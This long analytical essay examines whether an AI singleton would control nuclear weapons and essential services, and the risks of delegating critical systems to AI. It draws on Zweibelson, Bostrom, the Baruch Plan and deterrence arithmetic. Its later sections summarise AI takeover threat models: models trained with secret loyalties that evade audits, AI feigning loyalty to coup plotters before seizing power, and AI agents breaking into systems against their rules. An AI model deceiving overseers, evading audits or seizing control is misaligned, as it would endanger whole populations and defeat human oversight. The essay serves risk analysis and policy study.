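# Control of nuclear weapons and essential services by an AI singleton, and the risks of delegating critical systems to AI

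## The claim and the terms it uses

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a tool for thinking about humanity's long-term future. Ben Zweibelson wrote about it for military readers in *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), published in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*. Zweibelson, a retired US Army infantry officer, was then director of the Strategic Innovation Group at U.S. Space Command. His article concerns a future artificial intelligence (AI) that takes over the central decisions of a whole society, including those about defence. He wrote that such a singleton "would directly control all security apparatuses, including nuclear strategies".

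He asserts this in his own voice. In the same sentence, he bases the claim on the singleton's "assumed total control of all aspects of a society", since whatever controls everything also controls the armed forces. He does not explain there how an AI would come to command a missile crew or a submarine. In the endnote, he remarks only that AI control of weapons of mass destruction has become a cliché of films and television. So the claim is a deduction that depends entirely on what he takes the word "singleton" to mean.

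In the next paragraph, Zweibelson reports that many military professionals considering AI "leap to this concern" that a superintelligent creation would threaten its creators, and that nobody could therefore trust it with nuclear weapons or with essential services such as power and information. He calls the reaction understandable, but he cites no survey and names no officer, so the passage is one well-placed observer's impression of his profession. He doesn't measure how common the view is or argue that it is correct. He also doesn't fully share it. Later in the article, he describes much of the panic about robotic overlords as irrational and traces it to popular culture, though he holds that a real singleton would be stranger and harder to outwit than any machine in the films.

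### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom's paper, written in 2005 and published in a philosophy journal in 2006, expands on his informal remarks from 2002. He gives the agency at the top two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory, which is a good deal less than control over "all aspects of a society".

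Bostrom's definition of a singleton is not limited to machines. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could thwart its plans. Bostrom also describes a case in which no person or office issues orders. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people accept the code, and can detect and punish those who break it, the holdouts do better by joining. If the code is detailed enough to produce coordinated behaviour across the whole world, he counts the result as a singleton.

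These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every party would rather avoid, but they may have little else in common. Bostrom stresses that a singleton could contain many different independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions that guarantee security. A singleton must also have no outside rivals, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies could challenge it.

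Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, mainly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and beyond. He does not assume that this would be good. A singleton could end arms races, but it would also concentrate risk. Neighbours can overtake a bad state today, intervene in it or take in its emigrants, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to do these things.

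In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, a companion article in the same issue, Zweibelson (2023) grants that the agency could be an individual, a group or some future world government rather than an AI, but he sets those cases aside because no human ruler has ever held all of humanity for long. He also departs from Bostrom's definition in a way that bears directly on nuclear weapons. In *The Singleton Paradox* he imagines one nation's singleton at war with another's, and asks what would happen to the nuclear balance if one nuclear power put an AI singleton in charge of all its defence and policy. Neither example contains a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since each machine still faces a rival that can threaten its supremacy. A government could hand its nuclear decisions to an AI in a world very like the present one, where other countries keep their own arsenals and no agency is supreme.

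### Superintelligence and the singularity

Zweibelson takes the definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's later book of that name: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Superintelligence is an ability and "singleton" refers to a position of power, so either can exist without the other. A world republic of ordinary people would be a singleton without superintelligence, while several superintelligent systems of similar strength that could check one another would not form a singleton. Zweibelson accepts that a single superintelligent human, like a superintelligent machine, would not automatically have authority over everyone else.

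The technological singularity also differs from a singleton, because it is an event in the history of technology. Zweibelson credits the term to the mathematician Vernor Vinge and its popularity to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He describes the singularity as the point at which machines can teach and improve themselves, or people merge with their technology, so that change goes beyond anything unmodified humans can follow. It might leave several powers in place, or it might lead to a singleton if one system or its owners gained a decisive lead and used it to stop everyone else from catching up, which is one of the routes Bostrom describes.

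A government could connect an AI of modest ability to a missile-warning network, or a utility could let one run a pumping station, without waiting for superintelligence. Writing in 2023, Zweibelson put superintelligent singletons decades if not centuries away. That estimate does not affect his claim about what a singleton would control, and it does not indicate when delegation becomes dangerous.

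### Deterrence, command and essential services

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by convincing a rival that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain from attacking. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If one side could destroy the other's whole nuclear force in a first strike, the other could not credibly threaten to retaliate, and in a crisis both sides would have a reason to fire early. Leaders whose force can survive a first strike can wait instead.

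Nuclear command, control and communications, usually shortened to NC3, consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links that warn leaders of an attack, carry their orders to the nuclear forces, and keep those forces from firing without an order. It has to avoid two opposite failures: a valid order that never arrives, and a launch that nobody validly ordered. (The steps from the first sensor reading to the launch come later, with the places where AI enters them.)

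Launch authority is the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the President holds it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects official statements, several of which describe nuclear use as the President's decision. Physical control requires a working link to the forces, which a president can lack despite having full authority, and which an intruder in the network might be able to interfere with. A system that selects which warnings reach the President could also influence a decision to launch without having launch authority or any connection to a missile. "Control of nuclear weapons by an AI" can mean authority, physical control or influence, and the risks differ for each.

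Zweibelson also makes an argument about deterrence that goes beyond his definition. He observes that people on every side have so far devised and run all nuclear strategy, and he credits the avoidance of nuclear war partly to an outlook that humans share even across hostile ideologies. A machine might lack that outlook, and he asks, without answering, whether the other nuclear powers would keep to the existing balance if one of them let such a machine decide. I would add that this question arises for any state that lets a machine direct its nuclear strategy, whether or not the machine is a singleton.

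Essential services are those whose loss quickly endangers a population, such as electricity, water and communications. Zweibelson's military professionals mention them alongside nuclear weapons, and in both cases a bad decision could kill a great many people. But a nuclear force succeeds by never firing, so a system controlling it is nearly always right to do nothing, whereas an electricity grid needs constant adjustment and can fail through inaction. An argument for keeping AI away from a launch decision therefore needs further support before it applies to the grid.

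### Delegation and the loop

Delegation means giving an AI system all or part of a task or decision that a person used to handle. A military that let software fire a missile without a new order from a person would be delegating the entire launch decision. Using software to pick out suspicious satellite images or rank a president's options delegates part of the work that leads up to that decision.

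Public assurances mostly address full delegation to AI. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes their agreement as a sign of growing international consensus. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that the pledge was easy to make because fully autonomous nuclear weapons were never very likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says a leader is very unlikely even to consult an AI when considering a strike. That seems too confident, because if analysts lower down the chain already use an AI, its output can reach the leader's briefing without the leader deciding to consult it.

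People usually describe degrees of delegation by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts unsupervised. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a weapon that moves between these settings, the Phalanx. The US Navy has used this rapid-firing gun since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the sailor can switch it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. A sailor who watches it in that mode, ready to stop it, is on the loop.

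The official source of these terms is less tidy than many accounts suggest. According to the Arms Control Association, the US Department of Defense in 2012 adopted a definition of "in the loop" under which a weapon must require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". The directive that governs the subject, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), contains neither that wording nor the phrase "in the loop". Its glossary sorts weapons into categories instead:

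- A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, should engage only those targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Critics of autonomous weapons were using the loop terms at the time. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the directive came two days after the group's own report on the subject. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes that report's definition of human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026,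 equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with human-supervised ones and "out of the loop" with full autonomy.

The directive's semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their target by themselves after launch. Because a person chose the target, a human counts as being in the loop, even if nobody can call the missile back. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 update, would drop the loop terms for conventional weapons because they suggest continuous supervision, which many existing weapons never had. The directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For nuclear weapons, Horowitz finds "human in the loop" awkward but defensible, given what the weapons can do.

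The meaning of "human in the loop" also varies in nuclear policy. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. "Informing" includes the analysis of warning data, which happens well before any choice of target. The sentence doesn't specify whether a program that filters this data takes a human out of such an action, and the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines that would settle the question. Legislators have been no more precise about conventional weapons. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", oversight alone might meet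 the requirement, and that is closer to having a human on the loop than in it.

Zweibelson adds a position of his own, "under the loop", which all of humanity would occupy beneath a singleton. In each of the ordinary arrangements, some person or institution holds the authority, has delegated part of it to a machine, and can at least in principle take it back. Under an AI singleton, nobody else would have the authority to override the machine. What an established singleton would control is therefore a question about a definition and about supreme power, and no experiment can settle it at present. What governments and utilities may safely delegate to AI before any singleton exists depends on particular machines and the people who work with them, and accidents, tests and operating records provide evidence about it. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a system too unreliable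 for missile warning may never come near supreme power, and a singleton would keep whatever it controlled whether or not anyone had judged it trustworthy.

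## Does control of nuclear weapons follow from being a singleton?

Zweibelson goes from "singleton" to direct control of nuclear strategies in a single sentence, with the help of an assumption of total control. Bostrom's definition assumes less, and it supports an inference of its own:

1. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy.
2. A nuclear arsenal that somebody else can use independently is such a threat.
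3. Therefore a singleton can prevent the hostile use of every nuclear arsenal within its reach.

Step 1 is part of the definition. Step 2 is a claim about the world, and it holds in nearly every case. Even if a machine ran on hardware too widely scattered for any attack to destroy, a government with a hundred missiles could burn the cities the machine governs, and could demand concessions for holding its fire. The machine would have to bargain, so it would not be supreme. Step 2 fails if the singleton cares about nothing the missiles can hit. The conclusion still holds if the singleton can shoot down every missile, because it can then prevent their hostile use.

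Preventing an attack also requires more than the ability to retaliate, because a singleton that could only retaliate would depend on others choosing not to attack, as the nuclear powers do today.

Even so, the conclusion is weaker than Zweibelson's. It implies that the singleton has the power to block, but not that it directs nuclear strategy, which means choosing targets, setting alert levels, deciding when to threaten, and ordering a launch. Similarly, a police force strong enough to put down any armed revolt does not decide where each hunter points a rifle.

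### Three arrangements that fit the definition

The singleton might hold launch authority over every remaining weapon. This arrangement is closest to Zweibelson's wording, but an established singleton would have little use for a nuclear strategy because it has no rival to deter. Zweibelson suggests one reason to keep some kind of military force, which is that the singleton might venture into a galaxy that contains other intelligent life. It might also keep the weapons in case of rebellion, though it would rarely need to bomb its own territory if it can already prevent internal threats.

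Alternatively, the singleton could dismantle or disable every arsenal, leaving no nuclear strategy to direct. It would still need to own or monitor the mines, reactors and processing plants that could supply a new arsenal, because people would remember how to build a bomb.

A singleton could also leave the weapons in other people's custody, under rules that it can enforce. Bostrom allows for independent agents inside a singleton, and for a machine that only enforces a few background conditions. National crews might keep guarding their warheads while the singleton ensured that none could be fired at a city. Enforcement would have to work before a missile reached its target, so an inspectorate that reported violations to a court would be too slow. A lock that opened only with the singleton's consent might be enough.

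Zweibelson suggests that a superintelligent singleton might let societies believe they hold the keys to their own security when the keys are fake and have no lethal power. In practice, those societies would be disarmed without knowing it.

### Is a power to override enough?

Zweibelson could answer that these distinctions are superficial. Officers have physical custody of nuclear weapons, yet people still say that the president controls them. If a singleton can overrule any custodian whenever it likes, the custodians act with its permission. It could also take launch authority at any time, since by definition nobody could stop it. On this view, the singleton exercises control by choosing among the three arrangements.

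That is a good answer to who is ultimately in charge, and it is most convincing for a unified machine with its own goals, less so for other kinds of singleton. A democratic world republic might need a vote or a constitutional change before it could take the weapons from their custodians. If the singleton is a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else, there is no office that could override anything "at will".

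Stopping a launch and causing one are also different abilities. A singleton might be able to jam a submarine's missiles without being able to make the crew fire them, and nobody can launch a warhead that has been taken apart. This matters to people living under a singleton because one error by a machine with launch authority over a working arsenal could kill millions, while the same error after disarmament would launch nothing. So the reply supports a claim about final authority, but it does not justify the word "directly", and it leaves open how dangerous the arrangement would be.

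### What the assumption of total control does

Zweibelson avoids all this by assuming total control at the outset. His sentence is then true by stipulation, just as someone who owns every house in a town owns the house on the corner.

A statement of this kind gives no information about how likely a singleton is. Someone can accept it whether they put the chance of an AI singleton forming this century at one in two or one in a million. In the sentence before that statement, Zweibelson writes that how such an entity would go from arriving to having total control needs further serious research.

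If a singleton must be able to prevent the hostile use of every arsenal, then an agency that cannot do so is not yet a singleton. As long as the United States, Russia or China commands a nuclear force that can survive an attack, no other agency is supreme on Earth, however intelligent it may be. A would-be singleton must therefore have some means of neutralising those forces before it can become one, whereas Zweibelson presents this ability as a consequence of being one.

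### Rival singletons and the race between them

Much of Zweibelson's article concerns a world in which nobody has met that condition. Early on he describes an advanced military AI as a possible "singleton of defense and security activities" for whichever nation or group builds it. The national singletons that he later sets against each other in a winner-take-all war do not meet Bostrom's definition, which allows for several only if they are too far apart in the universe to affect one another. (Zweibelson remarks in an endnote that Bostrom did not explore a humanity spread over several planets. The paper he cites in his very next note deals with space colonies in its opening section.)

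The rival machines he has in mind are better described as very powerful national AI systems. Corrected this way, his predictions fall into two groups with different consequences for nuclear weapons.

The arms race Zweibelson describes would happen before any singleton exists. He expects that a bad actor might start it and that everyone else would eventually join. He imagines the United States, Israel and China all close to a superintelligent system. The first such system might persuade the other countries to give up their projects in return for protection, or it might start a nuclear war by striking a rival before the rival caught up. Governments might also strike first if they suspected that a competitor's system would protect only the competitor's people. People resisting a system's rise might also escalate to nuclear or biological weapons.

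All of these scenarios need several independent decision-makers, at least one of them with weapons that nobody else can switch off. Deterrence would still apply. A government might well want to attack the leading project if it believed that coming second meant permanently losing its independence. But if the leader had a survivable nuclear force, the attack could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Zweibelson also argues that a ban would be hard to enforce because AI is digital and lacks the radiological signature of a nuclear programme. This is an equally strong argument against a first strike, since an attacker could not be sure of having found every copy.

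He also considers an alliance of governments to prevent any singleton from forming, and calls it the most far-fetched scenario because humanity has no record of containing a technology in this way. A successful alliance might itself be hard to distinguish from a singleton, because a body that could stop any state from building a rival power would have at least the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition.

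The prediction that war would end concerns a singleton that is already established. Zweibelson reasons that organised violence would have no purpose if one entity could settle every dispute. Whether this would bring peace depends on the singleton's goals. He describes one that is good for all of humanity, one that favours only the people its creators specify, and one that is evil by human standards, which might end war by ending the human species. He also asks whether a singleton might let people keep fighting limited wars among themselves. Bostrom's definition allows this, provided that no war threatens the singleton. A singleton would end war between supreme powers, including nuclear war between states that can destroy each other, but it could choose whether to keep the peace among everybody else.

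### Whether a singleton would be worth having

Bostrom's case for a good singleton rests on problems that independent powers may be unable to solve even if each acts sensibly. One is arms races, which he notes are costly even without war. Another is a future race to colonise space, modelled by the economist Robin Hanson, which could use up resources that everyone might otherwise share. Bostrom also worries that a single state or small elite could gain a decisive technological lead and use it against everyone else. Such a group might itself become a singleton, so he proposes first creating one that would spread the benefits more fairly. Finally, competition might push human evolution in a terrible direction, and a singleton could change the conditions that favour that direction.

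Two nuclear rivals may both prefer to disarm while each fears being the only one that does. A singleton is attractive here because an authority that could reliably disarm both would remove that fear.

Bostrom weighs this against the danger of a bad singleton, which would have no neighbours to correct it and might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. He adds that some singletons would be heavily burdened by bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force could be dangerous where the opponents have significant power. Trying to prevent one could also be risky. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it, as a partial substitute for outside competitors.

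Permanence is the most serious of these objections because it rules out learning from the mistake. It does not settle the matter alone, since a large enough nuclear war could also do permanent harm, and a world of many armed states has to avoid one in every crisis. Weighing the two risks would require estimates of how long such a world can avoid that war and how often a singleton would turn out well, which Bostrom's paper does not provide.

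### The Baruch Plan

Bostrom expects that a catastrophe, such as a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, could speed up the formation of a singleton, and he notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. The nearest historical case for nuclear weapons came ten months after Hiroshima. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, proposed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that a single international authority control atomic energy.

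His starting point was a report by a panel led by David Lilienthal and advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. A committee under Dean Acheson, then US Under Secretary of State, had commissioned the report. The panel concluded that inspecting national nuclear programmes would never be enough. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the panel wanted an international body to own the dangerous materials and run the dangerous plants. The plants would be spread across many countries so that no state would be left helpless if the scheme collapsed.

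The speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Cheating would be easier to spot because nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so finding one would be a warning. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working effectively. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect them.

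This was the disarmament arrangement, applied by treaty. Baruch's speech did not give the authority bombers or the right to order a nuclear attack, and it left the penalties for the nations to agree. The authority would not have been a singleton either, because it had no power over taxes or territory and would have needed the armies of other great powers to punish a great power. A body can therefore hold a monopoly over nuclear technology without being supreme. Likewise, the United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it could not make the Soviet Union accept its plan.

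Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto. Only the United States had nuclear weapons at the time, and Zaidi and Dafoe add that the Soviet draft required states to destroy their bombs within three months and left the punishment of violators to each country's own laws.

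The dispute over sequence was hard to resolve because every sequence favoured one side. Baruch's plan began with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play, the secrecy of their research and of their ore deposits, and that his own government was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Americans were demobilising their conventional forces quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so they feared giving up the bomb without adequate controls and refused to do so.

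Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper difficulty in monitoring, because inspections thorough enough to convince Washington that no secret bomb programme existed would have given foreigners free access to the Soviet Union, which Stalin regarded as a danger in itself. Support for international control was also weak on both sides. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little urgency in giving it up. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his cables, reports that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but warns against taking this as a sign that he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

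Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less than he thought. Critics including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the UN's voting rules. The Commission adopted his proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

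Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan had so many causes of failure that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it, though they caution that it is a single case. The problem was mainly the transition. Both governments could imagine a world in which one authority held the dangerous technology, but to get there, each would have had to accept a period of weakness and trust a rival that had not yet given up its own advantages. A singleton would by definition not face this problem, but anyone trying to create one by consent still would.

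*Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book, notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, and at times the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured the alternative of force, a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. The article also gives Bostrom's reasons for thinking that a superintelligent machine with a similar lead might lack the inhibitions that restrain states. States rarely risk everything they have for the chance of gaining more, and their leaders have to worry about factions on their own side and about the human toll and the morality of destroying cities.

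These are conjectures about motive, and they depend on the machine's goals. A machine that valued what it already had would be as cautious about taking risks as any government, and one designed to care about human life would take the deaths into account. The comparison also assumes that the machine starts with a large advantage, because the United States already had the bombs in 1945.

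## How an AI could gain control of nuclear arsenals, and what stands in the way

There are three ways an AI system, or people using one, might try to overcome the nuclear forces that stand in the way of supremacy. A government might hand its forces to an AI for fear of falling behind a competitor. A small group, or an AI acting for itself, might seize forces that a military had already automated. Or a state with much better AI than its rivals might find and destroy their weapons. A handover or seizure brings control of one country's arsenal, and other countries would still have their weapons unless several governments had handed their forces to the same system. A path to a singleton would therefore probably have to end with a disarming attack, or a credible threat of one.

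### A government hands over its forces

Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a short story about handing national defence to AI. In late 2026 OpenAI announces artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, though Zweibelson also uses the term for superintelligence. China follows in 2027, partly through theft, and the US government takes over the American systems under emergency powers. By 2030 American AGI has produced defences that make incoming missiles harmless. It then begs US leaders for unrestricted access to every defence system, insisting that nothing else can stop the Chinese AGI, and on 27 May 2030 it takes total control of national defence. The Chinese AGI responds within 12 hours. The two machines cannot directly harm people, but they destroy each other and almost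 all advanced technology, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century.

Zweibelson offers this as an illustration, although he now expects AGI within about a decade, a much shorter timescale than he gave in 2023. No singleton appears in the story, since the handover gives one machine control of one country's forces and immediately provokes the other machine. Zweibelson also says little about the decision that matters most here. He gives the AI's argument for taking control but doesn't explain why leaders who already had a working missile shield accepted it.

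*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a slower route, in which governments automate their militaries step by step and no AI has to persuade anyone. A military without AI would lose to one that had it, and each step looks sensible because it saves time or money. (Civilian services can come to depend on AI in the same way.) Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, similarly expects slow procurement, aversion to risk and a strong preference for human control to delay automation until competitive pressure outweighs them. His essay, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), also describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated forces on both sides react to each other and do serious harm before any human understands what is happening. A government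 that expected to fight at that speed would have a reason to let its forces act without waiting for its own officers to decide.

This pressure is much stronger for some weapons than for others. A crew defending a ship or a city against missiles may have only seconds, so a faster system has an advantage. A missile submarine hidden at sea can retaliate as well after a day as after a minute, so a government that trusts its submarines to survive gains almost nothing by letting an AI launch their missiles faster. Zweibelson's AGI asks for control of every defence system together, but a government could give it control of the interceptors and keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

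Governments that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike face the most pressure to hand launch decisions to AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect that some nuclear powers might not keep to a rule that humans must control nuclear weapons. They think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet Union's system for automatic retaliation as a precedent. On this account, one country's progress towards a disarming attack could push another to hand over its launch decisions.

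Several people could stop an AI from gaining control of a nuclear arsenal. The head of state would have to give up a power they personally hold, officers would have to accept a machine's orders as lawful, and engineers would have to connect the AI to the nuclear forces. A panicked government could still do all of this quickly.

### A small group or an AI seizes automated forces

Coups have always needed soldiers, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. If robots and drones fully replaced soldiers, this check could disappear. A plotter would not need to control all of them, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

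Forethought, a research organisation, sets out four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

- A military could design its machines to obey one person, such as the head of state, even when the order is illegal. This might happen in a crisis, if the designers trained the machines to follow both the law and the commander without settling which comes first.
- A developer could give the machines a secret loyalty to somebody outside the chain of command.
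- Somebody with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over some of the machines and disable others. This would be easier if one AI project had designed most of them, since they would probably share the same weaknesses.
- A company or an official could secretly build a new force in automated laboratories and factories. Only this method would work against a military that had not already automated its own forces.

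An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought describes how such a system might reach an army. The head of an AI company replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI, which passes it on to later generations, and eventually the military buys one of these systems. The army's own tests may come too late to detect the loyalty, because AI systems inside the company could already have put a great deal of effort into getting it past them.

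All of this requires AI much more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published its analysis in April 2025. The analysis acknowledges that the deception researchers could then train into a model was basic and easy to discover, and that adding it took enough technical work for colleagues to notice. Whether secret loyalties become a practical danger depends on whether detection improves as quickly as concealment, which Forethought doesn't claim to know. It is particularly worried that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or will not see enough of the model and its training data.

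Coup plotters could mistake an AI that was pretending to be loyal for one that was loyal. Forethought suggests that their coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power for themselves. This is the clearest way a human conspiracy could leave an AI in control of a state.

A coup leader who seized control of a state might still not control its nuclear weapons. The leader could claim launch authority from the capital, but the claim would work only if missile and submarine crews elsewhere accepted it. They might refuse the order or not know whose orders were valid. Human crews therefore provide some protection against a usurper, and a military would lose that protection if it automated their jobs.

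A plotter whom every crew obeyed would still control only one country's weapons. Forethought thinks a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually let the coup's leaders control the rest of the world, but this assumes that rapid AI progress has already given that country extreme dominance over the others. Other nuclear powers would first have to lose their ability to retaliate.

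Forethought's proposed safeguards mostly aim to prevent any one person from having enough machines to stage a coup. Militaries would buy AI from several independent developers and divide control of it among several officials. Auditors would inspect the code and training data for hidden loyalties, and AI companies would maintain security that protects even against their own senior executives. A determined leader might remove some of these protections, but Forethought still considers them worthwhile because it expects that many potential plotters would attempt a coup only if they saw an easy chance.

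In 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems without authorisation, and Rendall and colleagues cite official reports on such incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. An AI that exceeded its orders could attempt to seize nuclear weapons without a human plotter. These incidents do not show that an AI agent could reach a nuclear weapon, however. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that US nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. An agent would need a person or a piece of equipment to carry its code into an isolated system, and would then have to produce an order that the crew and the hardware accepted as genuine. Goldstein and Salib leave open whether advanced AI could attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Blocking a real order would probably be easier than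 forging one, and could be enough to weaken deterrence.

### A state disarms its rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its opponents in most conflicts, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat the deterrents too, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would make the state a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

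They list several technologies that might create a monopoly. New sensors could make the ocean "transparent", leaving submarines nowhere to hide. AI might locate mobile launchers on land, and much better missile defences could stop any missiles that survived the first attack. Goldstein and Salib discuss a more elaborate version by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which superintelligent systems find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" that disables the enemy's command systems.

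Whatever the technology, the attacker would have to find nearly every weapon, track it until the moment of attack, and strike all of them at almost the same time. It would also have to do this to every nuclear power that could threaten it. Destroying most of a rival's weapons would not be enough, because the few that remained could still destroy several cities.

Suppose that a country has 10 missile submarines at sea and that an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of them. If each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 10 is

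0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60, or about 60%.

So there is a 40% chance that at least one submarine survives. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 10, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, since 0.999<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.99.

Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds, but less than one might expect. If each surviving submarine launches 16 missiles, and the defence has an independent 95% chance of stopping each one before it releases its warheads, the chance of stopping all 16 is 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about 44%. The attacker's chance of avoiding damage from any one submarine, either by destroying it or by stopping all its missiles, is then 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.44) ≈ 0.97. For all 10 submarines the chance is about 75%, which leaves a one in four chance that at least one missile gets through.

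In reality the attacks would not be independent. If the attacker relies on one new kind of sensor to find every submarine, a flaw in the sensor could save them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In the extreme case, the sensor finds all 10 submarines 95% of the time and none of them the other 5%. The chance of destroying each submarine is still 95%, but the chance of destroying all 10 is now also 95%, so this kind of dependence helps an attacker who needs to destroy them all. At the other extreme, at most one submarine survives any attack, and the chance of destroying all 10 is only 50%. So if the attacker knows only that it has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine, its chance of destroying all 10 could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

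A 99% chance of total success would require at least a 99% chance against each submarine, however the outcomes were linked. These chances would also change during the attack, because the loss of one submarine could alert the others, whose crews might then move or launch. The attacker couldn't measure these chances properly in advance, because it couldn't rehearse on the enemy's real submarines while they were trying to stay hidden. An AI might give its government a very precise estimate that nobody could check until the attack had begun.

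### Would existing arsenals still deter?

The main objection to an AI-built singleton is that existing nuclear arsenals would deter anyone from trying to become one. Goldstein and Salib think these arsenals may be hard for AGI to defeat because they are simple. The first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment, and missiles can fly with technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise. The United States divides its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, so an attacker would have to solve three different problems at the same time. Better AI would improve submarine detection, but physics limits how much information about a submarine's engine noise can travel through churning seawater.

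Goldstein and Salib present this as a reason for doubt rather than proof that deterrence will hold. They believe the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate how much it could change, and the next most common is to imagine an AI that can do anything.

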